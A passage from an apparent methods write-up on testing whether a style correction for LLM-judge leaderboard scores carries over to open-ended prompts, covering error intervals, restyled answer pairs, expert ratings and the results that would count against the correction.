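| Average | 68 | 68 | 0 |

The evaluator should therefore check each model separately. If the errors for single answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, 400 rated answers per model give an interval of about ±2 points around each model's average error. That is a lot of ratings, but far fewer may be enough to reveal a large failure.

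If a plot of the errors against length shows that experts rate long answers higher than predicted and short ones lower, the correction has removed some real quality. If it shows the reverse, the correction has left some of the judge's preference for length in the scores. The experts may share that preference, so some of the pairs they rate should consist of an answer and a restyled copy of it, which ought to get equal ratings.

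### Results that would count against carry-over

An evaluator should decide before the tests how large a failure has to be to matter. For a style coefficient, that threshold depends on how much the models differ in style and how close their scores are. If two models differ by half a unit in length, an error of 0.1 in the coefficient shifts the gap between them by about 9 Elo points, which can change their order only if the gap is smaller than that.

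Any of the following results would then be evidence against using the correction on open-ended prompts:

- Coefficients from one checkable domain clearly lower agreement with accuracy in another.
- Restyled copies show that style has a different influence on open-ended choices, by more than the margin set in advance.
- Experts rate long open-ended answers consistently higher or lower than the corrected scores predict.
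- The corrected scores put models in a different order from the experts' ratings, and the intervals are narrow enough to rule out chance.

Failure to carry over between mathematics and coding is the weakest evidence against a correction, because the correction could still suit advice. It does show that the coefficients depend on the subject, so the evaluator would need new ones for advice anyway. The strongest evidence is a clear disagreement with expert ratings on the prompts where the leaderboard will use the correction, and good results on mathematics wouldn't outweigh it.

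Before concluding that the correction failed, the evaluator should check that the judge can recognise quality on these prompts at all. If a judge agrees with experts only half the time on pairs of equal length and similar formatting, the correction has almost nothing to recover, and the evaluator needs a different judge. Several judges performed at that level on the loosely matched pairs in WritingPreferenceBench.
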